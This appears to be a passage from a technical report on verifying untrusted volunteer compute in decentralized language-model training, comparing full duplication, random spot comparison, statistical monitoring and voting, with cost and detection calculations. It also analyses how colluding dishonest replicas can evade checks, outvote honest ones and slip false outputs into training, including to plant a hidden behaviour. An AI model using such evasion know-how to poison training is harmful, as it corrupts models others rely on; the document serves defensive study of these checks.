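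A complete second copy therefore adds $3A$ of downloads and $2A$ of uploads. If the second replica returns hashes or short sketches, it uploads almost nothing. With a single later request, it downloads $2A$ instead of $3A$. If volunteers send tables directly to each other, the previous stage's replica must also upload its output twice, unless the receiver forwards it.

Cruz reports that compression in Orion-100B reduced each table of activations from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2, a factor of 64. The machines were in five datacentres across the United States, with median speeds of 856 megabits per second for uploads and 1,322 for downloads. The table below gives the time to upload one copy of the activations at the median upload speed and at 100 megabits per second, a more typical speed for a home connection.

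| Size of one table | At 856 Mb/s | At 100 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|
| 140.6 MB, uncompressed | 1.3 s | 11 s |
| 2.2 MB, compressed | 0.02 s | 0.2 s |

The compression method comes from *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026). A small network called the encoder, added at the end of each stage, makes every token's row of numbers much shorter, and a decoder at the start of the next stage expands it again. Both train along with the rest of the model. In the paper's experiments, the method shrank tables by a factor of up to 128 without significantly slowing convergence, and it added little compute or memory. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 only halves the table. *ResBM* puts typical consumer connections at about 1 gigabit per second and datacentre links at about 300, so halving the data closes little of that gap.

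A check can compare the compressed tables directly. The encoder is part of the stage, so two honest replicas with the same weights and input should produce the same short rows, apart from rounding. Replicas send nothing else, so an error the encoder removes cannot reach the next stage.

### Finding the bottleneck

SWARM replicas can compute one micro-batch while sending and receiving others. The average time per micro-batch is then roughly the longest of the computing, uploading and downloading times:

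$$T = \max\left( C(1+c),\ \frac{(2+u)A}{b_{\text{up}}},\ \frac{(3+d)A}{b_{\text{down}}} \right)$$

Here $C$ is the GPU time for one micro-batch, and $b_{\text{up}}$ and $b_{\text{down}}$ are the upload and download speeds. A check adds a share $c$ of extra compute, $u$ uploaded tables and $d$ downloaded tables. The formula assumes each replica does one check for each of its own micro-batches. Using $m$ extra copies multiplies $c$, $u$ and $d$ by $m$, and checking only a share of the micro-batches multiplies them by that share. Reproducible kernels multiply $C$ by their slowdown $r$.

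Suppose a volunteer's GPU needs 1 second per micro-batch, and the connection uploads at 100 megabits per second and downloads at 300. The check covers both passes in one later request, so $c = 0.5$ and $d = 2$. With Orion-100B's table sizes, the times per micro-batch are:

| Size of one table | No check | Check that returns hashes or sketches | Check that returns whole tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140.6 MB | 22.5 s | 22.5 s | 45.0 s |
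| 2.2 MB | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |

Without compression, uploading takes up nearly all the time, and the GPU is idle for 96% of it. A check that returns only hashes doesn't reduce throughput as long as downloads are at least 2.5 times as fast as uploads, because it uses the idle GPU and spare download capacity. Returning whole tables halves the throughput. With compression, the run is more than 20 times faster, but the GPU becomes the bottleneck and either kind of check reduces throughput by a third.

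GPUs were also idle in early measurements of SWARM. In 2023, Ryabinin and colleagues ran transformer layers of several sizes on V100 GPUs connected at 500 megabits per second. The table gives the share of time the GPUs were busy.

| Model | No added network delay | 100 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, rows of 768 numbers | 18% | 3% |
| "xxlarge", rows of 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| GPT-3 size, rows of 12,288 | 82% | 60% |

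With the smaller models, these GPUs had enough idle time to compute several more copies, but their connections could not carry the extra tables. The larger model kept GPUs busier, leaving less spare compute for checks, because arithmetic grows faster than traffic as models get larger. Doubling the length of each row doubles the size of the tables but roughly quadruples most of the arithmetic. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law.

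They also tested a pool of 400 T4 GPUs on a model with ordinary layers. It processed 8.8 samples per second, compared with an estimated 19.3 on a perfect network. When all the layers in a stage shared one set of weights, throughput rose to 17.6, close to the limit of 19.2 for that design. Keeping a T4 fully busy took about 318 megabits per second of upload and 398 of download, even with 8-bit compression. An A100 needed 436 and 545. Averaging gradients, loading data and other traffic added roughly 100 megabits per second in total. These figures predate compression of the kind used in Orion-100B, so they are a better guide to the balance between GPUs and connections than to the bandwidth a current run would need.

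In Orion-100B, the machines alternated between training for an average of 100.2 minutes and synchronizing weights for 22.2 minutes. Duplicating stage outputs slows only the training phase. If GPUs are the bottleneck and a second copy doubles that phase, a full cycle grows from 122.4 to 222.6 minutes, so throughput falls to 55% of its original level instead of 50%. At Cruz's figure of $1.25 per GPU-hour, two days on 48 GPUs cost about $2,900. Training on the same amount of text with full duplication would cost about $5,200.

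Some of that extra work might fit into idle time. Cruz reports that the run trained about 65% as fast as it would have on GPUs in one place with fast connections. If the whole slowdown came from idle GPUs, a duplicate forward pass could fit into that time, but Cruz does not say how much of it did.

### Waiting for the slowest answer

A trainer that waits for all its replicas is held up by the slowest one. Suppose a replica responds in 1 second 90% of the time and in 5 seconds otherwise, for an average of 1.4 seconds. With two replicas running at once, both respond in 1 second only 81% of the time, and the average wait is 1.76 seconds. With five, the average is 2.64 seconds.

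The trainer can end a vote before every answer arrives. If it asks five honest replicas and continues once three outputs match, it waits 5 seconds only when at least three of them are slow. The average wait is then 1.03 seconds, shorter than for a single replica, but the trainer uses five times the compute. Choosing the second replica only after the first has answered makes the choice harder for an attacker to predict, but it raises the average wait to 2.8 seconds because the two delays add up.

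Waiting does not always reduce throughput, because replicas can work on other micro-batches in the meantime. Ryabinin and colleagues tested this by adding about 100 milliseconds of network delay. With "xxlarge" layers, the time per batch rose by 9% in SWARM and by 171% in GPipe, a conventional pipeline system whose machines wait for specific neighbours. SWARM's queues can hide the wait for a vote in the same way, if there are enough micro-batches in progress:

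$$\text{throughput} = \frac{\text{micro-batches in progress}}{\text{time each one takes}}.$$

This holds until the GPUs or connections reach their limit. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' SWARM experiment, 32 trainers served 128 workers, and each trainer sent one micro-batch at a time through the whole pipeline, so at most 32 workers could be computing at once. The others had time for duplicate work, but any added wait would have slowed the run.

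With the response times above, a micro-batch in that setup makes 32 stage visits and takes about 45 seconds. The 128 micro-batches of an update go through in four rounds. If the trainers check both passes at 14 stages, the options compare as follows:

| What the trainer does | Time per micro-batch | Time per update |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 45 s | 179 s |
| Asks two replicas at once and waits for both | 55 s | 220 s |
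| Asks the second after the first has answered, and waits | 84 s | 336 s |
| Forwards the first answer and checks before the update | 45 s | 179 s, plus the last few checks |

An operator could recover the lost time by adding trainers, which cost far less than GPU machines. Waiting would then matter mainly at the end of each update, when there are no new micro-batches to fill the queues.

Forwarding the first answer saves time only when mismatches are rare. If a false output is discovered after the micro-batch has moved on, leaving out the affected replicas' gradient totals loses an eighth of the update in the running example. One such loss per update slows progress to the equivalent of a complete update every 205 seconds, which is still faster than waiting for both replicas. Two losses on separate routes raise that to 234 seconds, which is slower than waiting. When two replicas in every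 pool are dishonest, nearly every micro-batch can produce a mismatch. A trainer should therefore wait for comparisons at first and start forwarding unchecked outputs once it has removed most of the dishonest replicas.

### Duplication compared with statistical monitoring

SENTINEL avoids duplicate work by comparing each table with its stage's running average. Its trusted verifiers, which in SWARM are the trainers, measure the difference in four ways, including the average gap between the numbers and the share of numbers whose sign has flipped. Each measure has its own threshold, which adapts to the differences over the last 100 steps. The method assumes most replicas in each pool are honest. The operator runs the first 1,000 steps on honest machines only, to establish the first averages and thresholds.

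Dolatabadi and colleagues compare this with duplication on the OpenWebText dataset under a mixture of attacks. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged replicas that were dishonest, with recall, the share of dishonest replicas that the system flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate work | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6,483 |
| SENTINEL | 91.9% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 12,966 |

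The top row is the conceptual estimate mentioned earlier, in which half the workers repeat the other half's work, so its speed is exactly half of SENTINEL's.

Half the original speed, or 6,483 tokens per second, is a reasonable estimate if GPUs are the bottleneck and the second replica repeats everything. If the replica skipped the weight gradients, the estimate would rise to about 7,800 with stored activations, or 8,600 with a repeated forward pass and one later request. Idle GPUs would raise all these figures. Reproducible kernels, slow connections, waiting for votes or settling mismatches could reduce the speed below 6,483.

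The speed given for SENTINEL leaves out the time its warm-up takes. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest starting with a single pipeline of 40 machines under the operator's control, then adding seven pipelines of volunteers. With an eighth of the machines, the first 1,000 steps would take as long as 8,000 steps at full speed. That would add 7% to the time for a run of 100,000 steps, but more than double the time for a run of 5,000, the length of most of their tests.

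Three of the eight replicas at each of the 13 exposed stages were dishonest, 39 in all. The detection percentages correspond to SENTINEL catching 34 of them and wrongly flagging three honest replicas. In the separate SWARM experiment with mixed attacks, SENTINEL flagged no honest replicas but caught only two thirds of the dishonest ones.

The five that it missed did little visible damage. The final loss was 3.784, compared with 3.778 in a run without attacks, so duplication could hardly have lowered it. But in a run that pays its volunteers, those five would have kept collecting payment.

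## Checking only a random sample of the work

One failed comparison can be enough to expose a dishonest replica, so a trainer can duplicate a small random share of the work instead of all of it. This takes far less computation than full duplication, but some false outputs get through before the first mismatch.

### How spot comparison works

Let $q$ be the share of micro-batches that the trainer checks at each stage. When a micro-batch reaches a stage, the trainer takes these steps:

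1. It picks a replica, sends the input and receives the output, as in ordinary SWARM training.
2. It makes a random draw that calls for a check with probability $q$. If the draw does not call for one, the trainer forwards the output.
3. If it does, the trainer picks another replica from the same pool at random and sends it the same input.
4. The trainer compares the two outputs. A mismatch goes to a vote or a referee.

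As with full duplication, the operator needs no spare machines or extra copies of the weights. If the second replica repeats all the work, the extra compute is a fraction $q$ of the total. If replicas repeat their forward pass and one later request covers both activations and activation gradients, the extra compute is only 2.5% at $q = 5\%$.

When only a sample is checked, making outputs match exactly can add much more GPU time than the checking itself, because reproducible kernels slow down every micro-batch, not just the sampled ones. *Verde* measured a 67% slowdown on an A100. With that slowdown, rerunning 5% of the work brings total GPU time to $1.67 \times 1.05 = 1.75$ times the original. With ordinary kernels and a tolerance for small differences between outputs, the total is 1.05 times the original.

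Sampling also produces fewer false alarms. At $q = 5\%$, the running example makes about 180 comparisons per update instead of 3,584. If one honest comparison in a thousand fails, a false alarm occurs about once every six updates, compared with three or four times per update under full duplication.

### How many false outputs get through

A false output causes a mismatch if the trainer checks it and the second replica is honest. (A dishonest second replica might return the same false output.) If $h$ is the chance that the second replica is honest, each false output has a chance $qh$ of causing a mismatch and a chance $1-qh$ of passing. All of $n$ false outputs pass with probability $(1-qh)^n$, so the chance of at least one mismatch is

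$$P(n) = 1-(1-qh)^n.$$

On average, $1/(qh) - 1$ false outputs pass before the first mismatch.

In the running example, a dishonest replica shares its pool with seven others, six of them honest, so $h = 6/7$. With $q = 5\%$, each false output has a 4.3% chance of causing a mismatch, and on average about 22 pass before the first mismatch. The chance of at least one mismatch reaches 50% after 16 false outputs, 95% after 69 and 99% after 106.

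How long this takes depends on how often the replica cheats. Each replica handles about 16 micro-batches per update. One that falsifies all of them causes a mismatch after about 1.5 updates on average, while one that falsifies 1% takes about 146. Both get 22 false outputs through before the first mismatch, so cheating less often lets a replica stay longer but doesn't let it do more harm in that time.

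| Share checked, $q$ | False outputs that pass first | Updates until a mismatch, if all outputs are false | Updates until a mismatch, if 1% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 116 | 7.3 | 729 |
| 5% | 22 | 1.5 | 146 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.7 | 73 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.4 | 36 |

These figures are for one replica, and the example has two dishonest replicas at each of 14 exposed stages. If all 28 falsify every output and every mismatch leads to a removal, about 580 false outputs get through at $q = 5\%$ before the last dishonest replica is removed, which typically takes four or five updates.

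### Keeping the choice unpredictable

The formula holds only if a replica can't predict which outputs the trainer will check. If the trainer checked every twentieth micro-batch, a dishonest replica could count the micro-batches and return correct outputs only for those. The trainer should therefore use private random numbers and make a separate draw at each stage. With a single draw for the whole pipeline, a dishonest replica checked at an early stage could warn another at a later stage.

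The trainer should also wait for the first answer before it contacts the second replica. If it sent both requests at once and both went to machines owned by the same attacker, the attacker would see that the inputs were identical and could safely return the same false output from both. An attacker who cheated only in such cases would never cause a mismatch. When the second request comes later, the first replica must answer without knowing who will check its output, or whether anyone will.

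In SWARM, the trainer holds the first output, so the replica can't change it. If volunteers send tables directly to one another, the first replica should send the checker a hash of its output before it can learn of a check. The next stage should then confirm that the hash matches the table it received. Otherwise, the replica could send a false table to the next stage and the correct one to the checker.

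It also helps if a check looks like ordinary work to the second replica. A replica that always cheats will then cheat on checks too, and the trainer compares every output it returns for a check. This doubles the rate of mismatches, so only about 11 harmful outputs get through instead of 22. But the trainer then has to send the forward and backward requests separately, which raises the extra compute from 2.5% to about 3.8%.

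### Spot-checking in volunteer computing

Sarmenta's *Volunteer Computing* (2001) introduced random checks of this kind for projects that hand out independent jobs. With probability $q$, the server gives a worker a job with a known answer. If the worker gets it wrong, the server discards everything that worker has returned in the current batch and can also ban the worker.

Sarmenta tested this on a program that draws fractal images, with five honest machines and five that falsified every result. A caught machine could return under a new identity after one second. When the server used voting, accepting any answer that two machines agreed on, half of the final results were wrong. Spot-checking reduced this to 17% with $q = 10\%$ and 4% with $q = 20\%$. With no dishonest machines present, spot-checking was also more efficient, at 90% for $q = 10\%$ and 79% for $q = 20\%$, compared with 52% for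 voting.

Known answers are harder to provide in a pipeline because the weights change with every update, so a trusted GPU would have to compute new answers each time. Sarmenta also warns that with a small set of test jobs, workers can learn to recognize a job that the server hands out repeatedly. Using a second replica avoids both problems, since any micro-batch can serve as a test, but the second replica may itself be dishonest.

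Discarding a caught worker's earlier results is what makes spot-checking so effective. If a worker falsifies a share $s$ of its $n$ jobs, it survives the batch with probability $(1-qs)^n$, and its false results count only if it survives. The expected number of false results that the server accepts from it is therefore

$$ns(1-qs)^n.$$

In a long batch, the average number of false results accepted is highest when the worker plans about $1/q$ of them. With $q = 5\%$, that means 20, of which the server accepts about seven on average. A longer batch does not increase this number, so the share of wrong results falls as batches grow.

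Training leaves much less time to discard work. Once the replicas have applied an update, only returning to a checkpoint can remove its effects, so a batch lasts for one update. In the running example, this gives each replica 16 micro-batches. With so few, a replica does the most damage by falsifying all of them, and it has a 50% chance of finishing the update without a mismatch.

### Checking trusted machines less often

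Sarmenta also proposed giving each worker a credibility, which is an estimate of the probability that its next result is correct. If a fraction $f$ of all workers are dishonest and a worker has passed $k$ checks, its credibility is

$$1-\frac{f}{k}$$

when banned workers can return under new names. If they cannot, the estimate is higher, at $1 - \frac{f}{(1-f)ke}$, where $e \approx 2.718$. The server accepts a result only when its credibility reaches a chosen threshold. Until then, it sends the job to more workers and combines the credibilities of those who agree.

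Sarmenta simulated 200 workers, a fifth of them dishonest, with a spot-check rate of 10%. Reaching an error rate of one in a million took about three times as long as running without checks. An ordinary majority vote would have taken 32 times as long as running without checks. A vote that waits for a fixed lead, which Brun and colleagues call iterative redundancy, would have taken 16 times as long.

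In the running example, where $f = 0.25$, a replica would need to pass 25 checks to reach a credibility of 99%. At $q = 5\%$, that takes about 31 updates. Even then, if a micro-batch passes through 14 such replicas, the chance that none of them returns a false output is only 87%. These figures also assume that every check is reliable, which is not quite true when the second replica may be dishonest.

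Credibility scores also address a weakness of plain spot-checking. A dishonest worker can return one false result, leave and rejoin under a new name, and Sarmenta notes that this would make spot-checking practically useless. With credibility scores, the server duplicates a newcomer's work until the newcomer has passed enough checks, so a new name brings no advantage. Rejoining a pipeline is also slow, because downloading a 10-gigabyte stage at 300 megabits per second takes about four and a half minutes.

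BOINC adopted a similar idea under the name adaptive replication. According to *Job replication*, a page of BOINC's documentation, the server decides at random whether to duplicate a job, with a probability based on the computer's measured error rate. If that rate is low, the server usually accepts a single result. A BOINC text quoted in the forum thread *Scheduling configurations updated* (2009) calls this rate $E(H)$, the recent error rate of host $H$. In another thread, *Quorum of one?*, a volunteer suggests that Einstein@Home accept single results from reliable computers, with occasional random double-checks. A reply says that most projects already use adaptive replication.

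In a pipeline, the operator could check everything a new replica does at first, then gradually check a smaller share of its work. Checking the first 100 micro-batches in full would take about six updates, which is little overhead if the replica stays for days.

The checking rate should not fall too far, because a replica can behave well until the operator trusts it and then start cheating. If the trainer checked only one output in a thousand, more than a thousand false outputs would pass before the first mismatch. A volunteer project can tolerate this if the same computer has already returned many thousands of correct results, because the share of wrong results stays low. In training, a thousand false outputs in quick succession could do serious damage, however well the replica behaved before. Sarmenta suggests treating results from later in a batch as less credible. A simpler precaution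 in a pipeline is to set a minimum rate, such as 5%, for every replica.

### Whether attacks act too fast for sampling

Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling because some attacks can damage training within a few iterations. They point to unprotected runs in which the loss rises sharply soon after six dishonest replicas at a time begin sending false activations. Nobody removes the attackers in these runs, so they do not show how well a model would recover if the attack ended after a few iterations.

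The objection is strong when each replica handles only one batch per iteration, as in most of their experiments. Six attackers then produce six false outputs per iteration. With $q = 5\%$ and $h = 6/7$, the chance of at least one mismatch is 23% per iteration, so the first mismatch takes more than four iterations on average to appear. Catching a given attacker takes about 23. SENTINEL also takes several iterations to ban an attacker, but it tests every output and limits the damage in the meantime, while spot comparison by itself does nothing about the outputs it did not sample.

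But, as with full duplication, the trainer can delay each update until all its comparisons are finished and stop the update if it finds a mismatch. The table gives the chance that an update is stopped in the running example, where each replica handles 16 micro-batches per update.

| Attack during one update | False outputs | Chance of a mismatch, $q=5\%$ | Chance of a mismatch, $q=20\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
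| One false output | 1 | 4% | 17% |
| One replica falsifies everything | 16 | 50% | 95% |
| Six replicas falsify everything | 96 | 98.5% | over 99.9% |
| All 28 dishonest replicas falsify everything | 448 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Random checks would almost always catch an attack by six replicas, like the ones in the training curves, and stop the first update it affected. Large attacks are therefore the easiest to block, even at a low sampling rate. But an attacker who sends only a few false outputs per update will usually get them into the weights.

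Holding back an update works only if the replicas of all stages wait for permission before changing their weights and one trusted machine collects the results from every trainer. The wait would last only a few seconds in the earlier timing example. Updates can't be held back in Agora and DiLoCo-SWARM, because their replicas update their weights independently between synchronizations. A false output there affects the weights of other stages long before the next synchronization.

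The trainer also has to do more than remove the replica it caught, because at $q = 5\%$ a mismatch suggests that the unchecked 95% may contain many more false outputs. The safest response is to discard the update and process the same micro-batches again. If all 28 dishonest replicas falsify everything, the first round of checks exposes about half of them, and exposing them all would typically take four or five rounds.

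Checking every output of the suspect update would expose nearly all of them at once. To allow this, the trainers must keep every table until the update is approved. The running example passes 3,840 tables between stages in each update. At the table sizes reported for Orion-100B, these would take up about 8 gigabytes compressed, or 540 gigabytes uncompressed.

A single false output could do a lot of damage if it contained extremely large activation gradients, because these could outweigh the correct gradients from all the other micro-batches. The trainer can guard against this without a GPU by checking the size of the numbers in every table. SENTINEL's tests include this check. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' main experiments, replicas that sent random numbers as activation gradients were banned after one iteration.

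Statistical tests and spot comparison therefore work well together. The operator could test every output for unusual values and use spot comparison to find false outputs that look normal, such as the reversed activation gradients that SENTINEL missed.

### IOTA's validators

The closest deployed relative of spot comparison is part of IOTA, the system behind Orion-100B. IOTA runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens. As Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, explain, participants called miners each train some of the model's layers. A central orchestrator coordinates them, and validators check their work:

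1. At a full synchronization, the miners that hold the same layers share their weights and update statistics.
2. A validator secretly chooses a miner at random and copies its state.
3. The validator receives the same inputs as the miner and repeats its forward and backward passes.
4. The validator compares its results with the miner's by cosine similarity and gives the miner a score, which determines its pay.

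The validator copies the miner's state because miners update their weights independently between synchronizations. It then has to follow the miner's work in sequence to keep its weights matched to the miner's. This also lets it find faults that comparing single outputs would miss. For example, if a miner skips its weight updates, its later outputs will drift from the validator's, though cosine similarity may be too coarse to reveal a small drift.

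Following one miner at a time is less efficient against constant cheating than comparing randomly chosen outputs. Suppose validators have enough GPUs to follow 5% of miners, and each follows a miner for a period of 16 micro-batches. A miner that falsifies everything goes unwatched for 19 periods on average and gets about 300 false outputs through. With the same compute, comparing 5% of individual outputs lets only about 20 through. This is because a validator following a miner checks 16 outputs in a row when one would have been enough. Against a miner that falsifies 1% of its outputs, the two methods do about equally well, because a period rarely contains more than one false output.

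Quinque and colleagues reduce this problem by making each monitoring period as short as their design allows, so that each validator can cover more miners. They also use pay to discourage cheating. A miner's score depends on how many backward passes it completed successfully while a validator monitored it, and the score expires after a fixed time. Because the miner cannot tell which periods will count, it can expect to lose about half its pay if it cheats in half of them.

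Checking a random sample works against miners who want tokens without doing the work, but not against an attacker willing to lose money to damage the model. To stop such an attacker, the orchestrator would also have to keep each miner's weights out of the merge until a validator had approved them. Validators follow only a small share of miners, so most weights would not have that approval.

### What has run in public

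IOTA's launch run, which trained a 15-billion-parameter model split into five stages, collapsed after opening to the public in June 2025. *Subnet 9 Validating*, Macrocosmos' instructions for validators at the time, describes the same reruns and cosine comparisons. Cruz blames both overload and attacks, but does not say how much each contributed or whether validators identified any attackers. The failure therefore shows that validators were not enough to keep this run going, but it does not show whether random checks had failed to detect cheating.

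In July 2025, the team cut the test model to 1.5 billion parameters and three stages. The team ran more than 700 controlled experiments on this smaller model between August 2025 and April 2026, then scaled up to Orion-100B. The Orion-100B run used rented machines, and Cruz lists contributions from untrusted participants as a later step.

Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 IOTA* directs volunteers to Train at Home, an application that lets anyone contribute a computer. Cruz describes it as a working public swarm built on the same technology as Orion-100B, but adds that training large models this way at an acceptable speed and quality will take further work. Since 2025, Macrocosmos may have changed how it checks participants. Its documentation now has pages titled "Auditor Payout System" and "Scoring, Rewards & Kicking", which suggests that it pays auditors and removes some participants.

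No public run appears to have checked a volunteer's outputs against those of other replicas of the same stage. Pluralis' Node-0 checked only participants' code. The detection rates in the running example are therefore calculated, and no operator has published figures from a live pipeline to compare them with.

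## When one attacker controls several replicas of a stage

Accidental errors almost never match, but two machines controlled by one attacker can return identical false tables. They can then pass a comparison or win a vote if they are in the same replica pool. They can also defeat recomputation by a neighbour if they run neighbouring stages.

### Choosing when to lie

The earlier voting formulas assume that all wrong machines return the same false output. Brun, Bang and colleagues make the same assumption in *Self-Adapting Reliability in Distributed Software Systems*, but treat failures as independent, so the chance that one machine lies does not depend on which others are in the vote. They concede that no redundancy helps if all machines fail on the same task. An attacker who looks at each vote and lies only when it is safe falls between these two cases.

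Staab and Engel's *Collusion Detection for Grid Computing* distinguishes unconditional colluders, who always return the same false result, from conditional colluders, who lie only when they know they hold the majority. Conditional colluders win nearly every vote in which they lie, so a trainer that punishes whoever loses a vote will rarely punish them.

To do this, colluders have to know that they are in the same vote and how many replicas the trainer has asked. They can tell they are in the same vote if they receive identical inputs. Staab and Engel point out that varying the number of replicas makes it harder to work out how many there are. Two colluders who receive the same input would then not know whether they face one honest replica or three.

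As with spot comparison, it also helps to ask for one output at a time. In the running example, two of eight replicas are dishonest. Suppose the trainer wants three copies and asks a colluder first. If the colluder lies, there is a 2/7 chance (29%) that its accomplice is among the next two replicas asked. In the other 71% of cases, the colluder loses the vote. Asking one at a time adds the waiting time calculated earlier.

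Arantes, Friedman and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic Byzantine Tolerance for Cloud Computing* that conditional colluders do little harm. These machines lie only when every machine given the task belongs to the attacker. If a fifth of a large population is dishonest and each task goes to four machines, the attacker spoils on average one task in $5^4 = 625$, and the system completes the rest correctly.

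Arantes and colleagues overcount when they credit each dishonest machine with working on all 624. A machine that has already been chosen needs only three accomplices, so it does about 124 honest tasks for each false one. They also argue that many iterative calculations recover from an occasional false step, so the attacker contributes more than it destroys. This is less reassuring for a pipeline, because one success in 625 gives nearly six false outputs per update with the running example's 3,584 comparisons, and an attacker could use them to plant a hidden behaviour that does not raise the loss.

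### Counting the dishonest draws

Colluders can succeed more or less often depending on how many of them the trainer happens to pick. If two replicas in a pool of eight are dishonest, the trainer can pick 28 different pairs, one of which is entirely dishonest. It can pick 56 different groups of three, six of which contain both colluders. The table extends these counts to five copies and to a third colluder.

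| Dishonest replicas in the pool | Copies | All copies dishonest | Most copies dishonest | At least one copy dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 46% |
| 2 of 8 | 3 | never | 10.7% | 64% |
| 2 of 8 | 5 | never | never | 89% |
| 3 of 8 | 2 | 10.7% | 10.7% | 64% |
| 3 of 8 | 3 | 1.8% | 28.6% | 82% |
| 3 of 8 | 5 | never | 17.9% | 98% |

If the errors were independent, a false output would almost never win these votes. Two broken replicas in a vote of three would return different wrong outputs, so the trainer would find no majority.

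The risk accumulates along the pipeline. With two colluders in every pool, the chance that a micro-batch loses at least one three-way vote over 16 stages is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{6}{56}\right)^{16}\approx 84\%.$$

If the first and last stages are honest, this falls to 80% for the forward pass. If the trainer draws new replicas for the backward pass, the figure rises to 96%. Without any checks, about 98% of micro-batches would pass through a dishonest replica in at least one of the 14 exposed stages on the forward pass alone. Tripling the work therefore gives little protection if the colluders can always tell when they have a majority.

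### Unanimity or majority

The trainer can accept an output only if every replica it asked returned the same one. In the running example, each pool has only two colluders, so they cannot get a false output accepted when the trainer asks three replicas. With a third colluder in each pool, they could do so in 1.8% of votes, compared with 28.6% under a majority rule.

If the trainer requires unanimity, a single differing output is enough to block agreement. One dishonest replica in a pool of eight takes part in 37.5% of three-way votes and can force a mismatch in all of them. If the trainer responds to each mismatch by running the stage on more replicas, the attacker wastes GPU time without getting any false output accepted.

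Reputation scores limit how long this can go on. Arantes and colleagues simulated a rule that raises a machine's reputation by 20% after a correct result and lowers it by 40% after a wrong one. The scheduler needed fewer copies as the malicious machine's reputation fell. When the scheduler aimed for 97% confidence, a machine that falsified one result in ten kept the number of copies high for five times as long as one that falsified every result. At 99.9% confidence, the number stayed high for only twice as long.

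A referee is a better defense because it needs only one honest replica. The trainer can require all replicas to agree and send every mismatch to the referee. A false output then passes only if every replica is dishonest, and the referee identifies any dishonest replica that blocks agreement.

### When the colluders outvote honest replicas

Losing a vote is especially dangerous if the trainer bans the volunteers who lose. In *Modeling and Performance Evaluation of Colluding Attack in Volunteer Computing Systems*, Watanabe, Funabiki and colleagues (2012) warn that collusion undermines schemes that judge participants by whether they voted with the majority.

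In the running example, suppose the trainer compares three replicas' outputs in each vote and bans any replica that is outvoted, while the two colluders lie only when both are in the vote. They win for the first time after about nine votes on average, and the trainer bans an honest replica. With seven replicas left, the next win takes seven votes on average, then five, then three and a third, and so on. If no replacements arrive, the colluders remove all six honest replicas after about 28 votes. Each stage holds 256 votes per update, so this takes little more than a tenth of one update.

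A trainer should therefore ban a replica only on stronger evidence, such as a referee's ruling or more matching outputs than there can be colluders in the pool. Saad and Saia, in *A Theoretical and Empirical Evaluation of an Algorithm for Self-Healing Computation*, use the double ban described earlier, setting aside both machines in a dispute, so the attacker loses a machine each time it removes an honest one. In the example above, the colluders could not win a second vote because only one of them would remain. The algorithm readmits a group's members once nearly half of them have been set aside, so the group doesn't run out of machines. Their guarantees hold only if the dishonest share of all machines is at most slightly less than a quarter.

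No voting rule works once colluders make up most of a pool. For example, an attacker who controls five of eight replicas can win even a vote of the whole pool.

Statistical monitoring has the same limit. When SENTINEL flags more than half of a stage's replicas, it treats this as a natural change in the data, clears the flags and lets the new outputs update its running average. Dolatabadi and colleagues reason that an attack by more than half the replicas would violate their assumptions and look the same as a genuine change. A majority of colluders could therefore move the average towards their own false outputs. The printed algorithm is stricter than this description, because it adds violations and bans replicas before checking whether more than half were flagged.

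Colluders may not need a majority to trigger this rule. In tests with three dishonest replicas out of eight, SENTINEL remained effective when up to 60% of the attackers acted at the same time, but above that it flagged many more honest replicas. Three colluders and two wrongly flagged honest replicas make up more than half of a pool of eight.

### Can random placement keep an honest majority?

An operator usually does not know which machines are dishonest and can only hope that they are spread evenly across the stages. Dolatabadi and colleagues derive how many dishonest machines a run can contain before some stage is likely to lose its honest majority. With $p$ stages of $d$ replicas each and $b$ dishonest machines in total, each replica is dishonest with probability $q = b/(dp)$.

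For a stage to lose its honest majority, at least $d/2$ of its replicas must be dishonest, when the expected number is $qd$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random values strays from its average, gives

$$\Pr[\text{no honest majority at one stage}] \le \exp\left(-2d\left(\tfrac12-q\right)^2\right).$$

The probability that this happens at any stage is at most $p$ times as large. Requiring the result to be no more than $\epsilon$, the failure probability the operator will accept, and solving for $b$ gives

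$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac d2 \ln\frac p\epsilon}.$$

With 16 stages and $\epsilon = 1\%$, the right-hand side of the formula is about −23 for pools of eight, so the formula guarantees nothing. It allows dishonest machines only when each stage has at least 16 replicas. The table compares the formula's limit with an exact count, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways to place $b$ dishonest machines at random.

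| Replicas per stage | Machines in total | Dishonest machines allowed by the formula | Allowed by an exact count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | none | 8 (6%) |
| 16 | 256 | 5 (2%) | 38 (15%) |
| 32 | 512 | 82 (16%) | 119 (23%) |
| 64 | 1,024 | 266 (26%) | 313 (31%) |

The formula is strict for small pools because Hoeffding's inequality allows the widest possible spread. When few machines are dishonest, their number varies much less from pool to pool. An operator should use the exact count instead, which is easy to compute.

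Even the exact count allows far fewer dishonest machines than the running example contains. The example has 32 dishonest replicas, a quarter of the total, and places exactly two in each pool, as Dolatabadi and colleagues did in their experiments. If the same 32 were placed at random, there would be a more than 80% chance that at least half the replicas in some pool were dishonest. Their experiments therefore do not test how well SENTINEL works when dishonest replicas are spread unevenly.

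An honest majority in the pool also does not guarantee an honest majority in every vote. Three colluders in a pool of eight can win 28.6% of three-way votes. SWARM sends newcomers to the most loaded stage instead of placing them at random, so an operator who relies on these limits would have to change that rule.

### Thin pools and false identities

The risk is greater when each stage has only a few replicas. Orion-100B had three per stage, all on rented machines. If volunteers filled pools of that size at random, and a quarter of them worked for one attacker, the attacker would control at least two of the three replicas in 16% of pools. Over 14 exposed stages, the chance of at least one such pool would be 91%. The chance that the attacker would control every replica of some stage would be 20%, and no comparison within that stage's pool could then reveal a false output.

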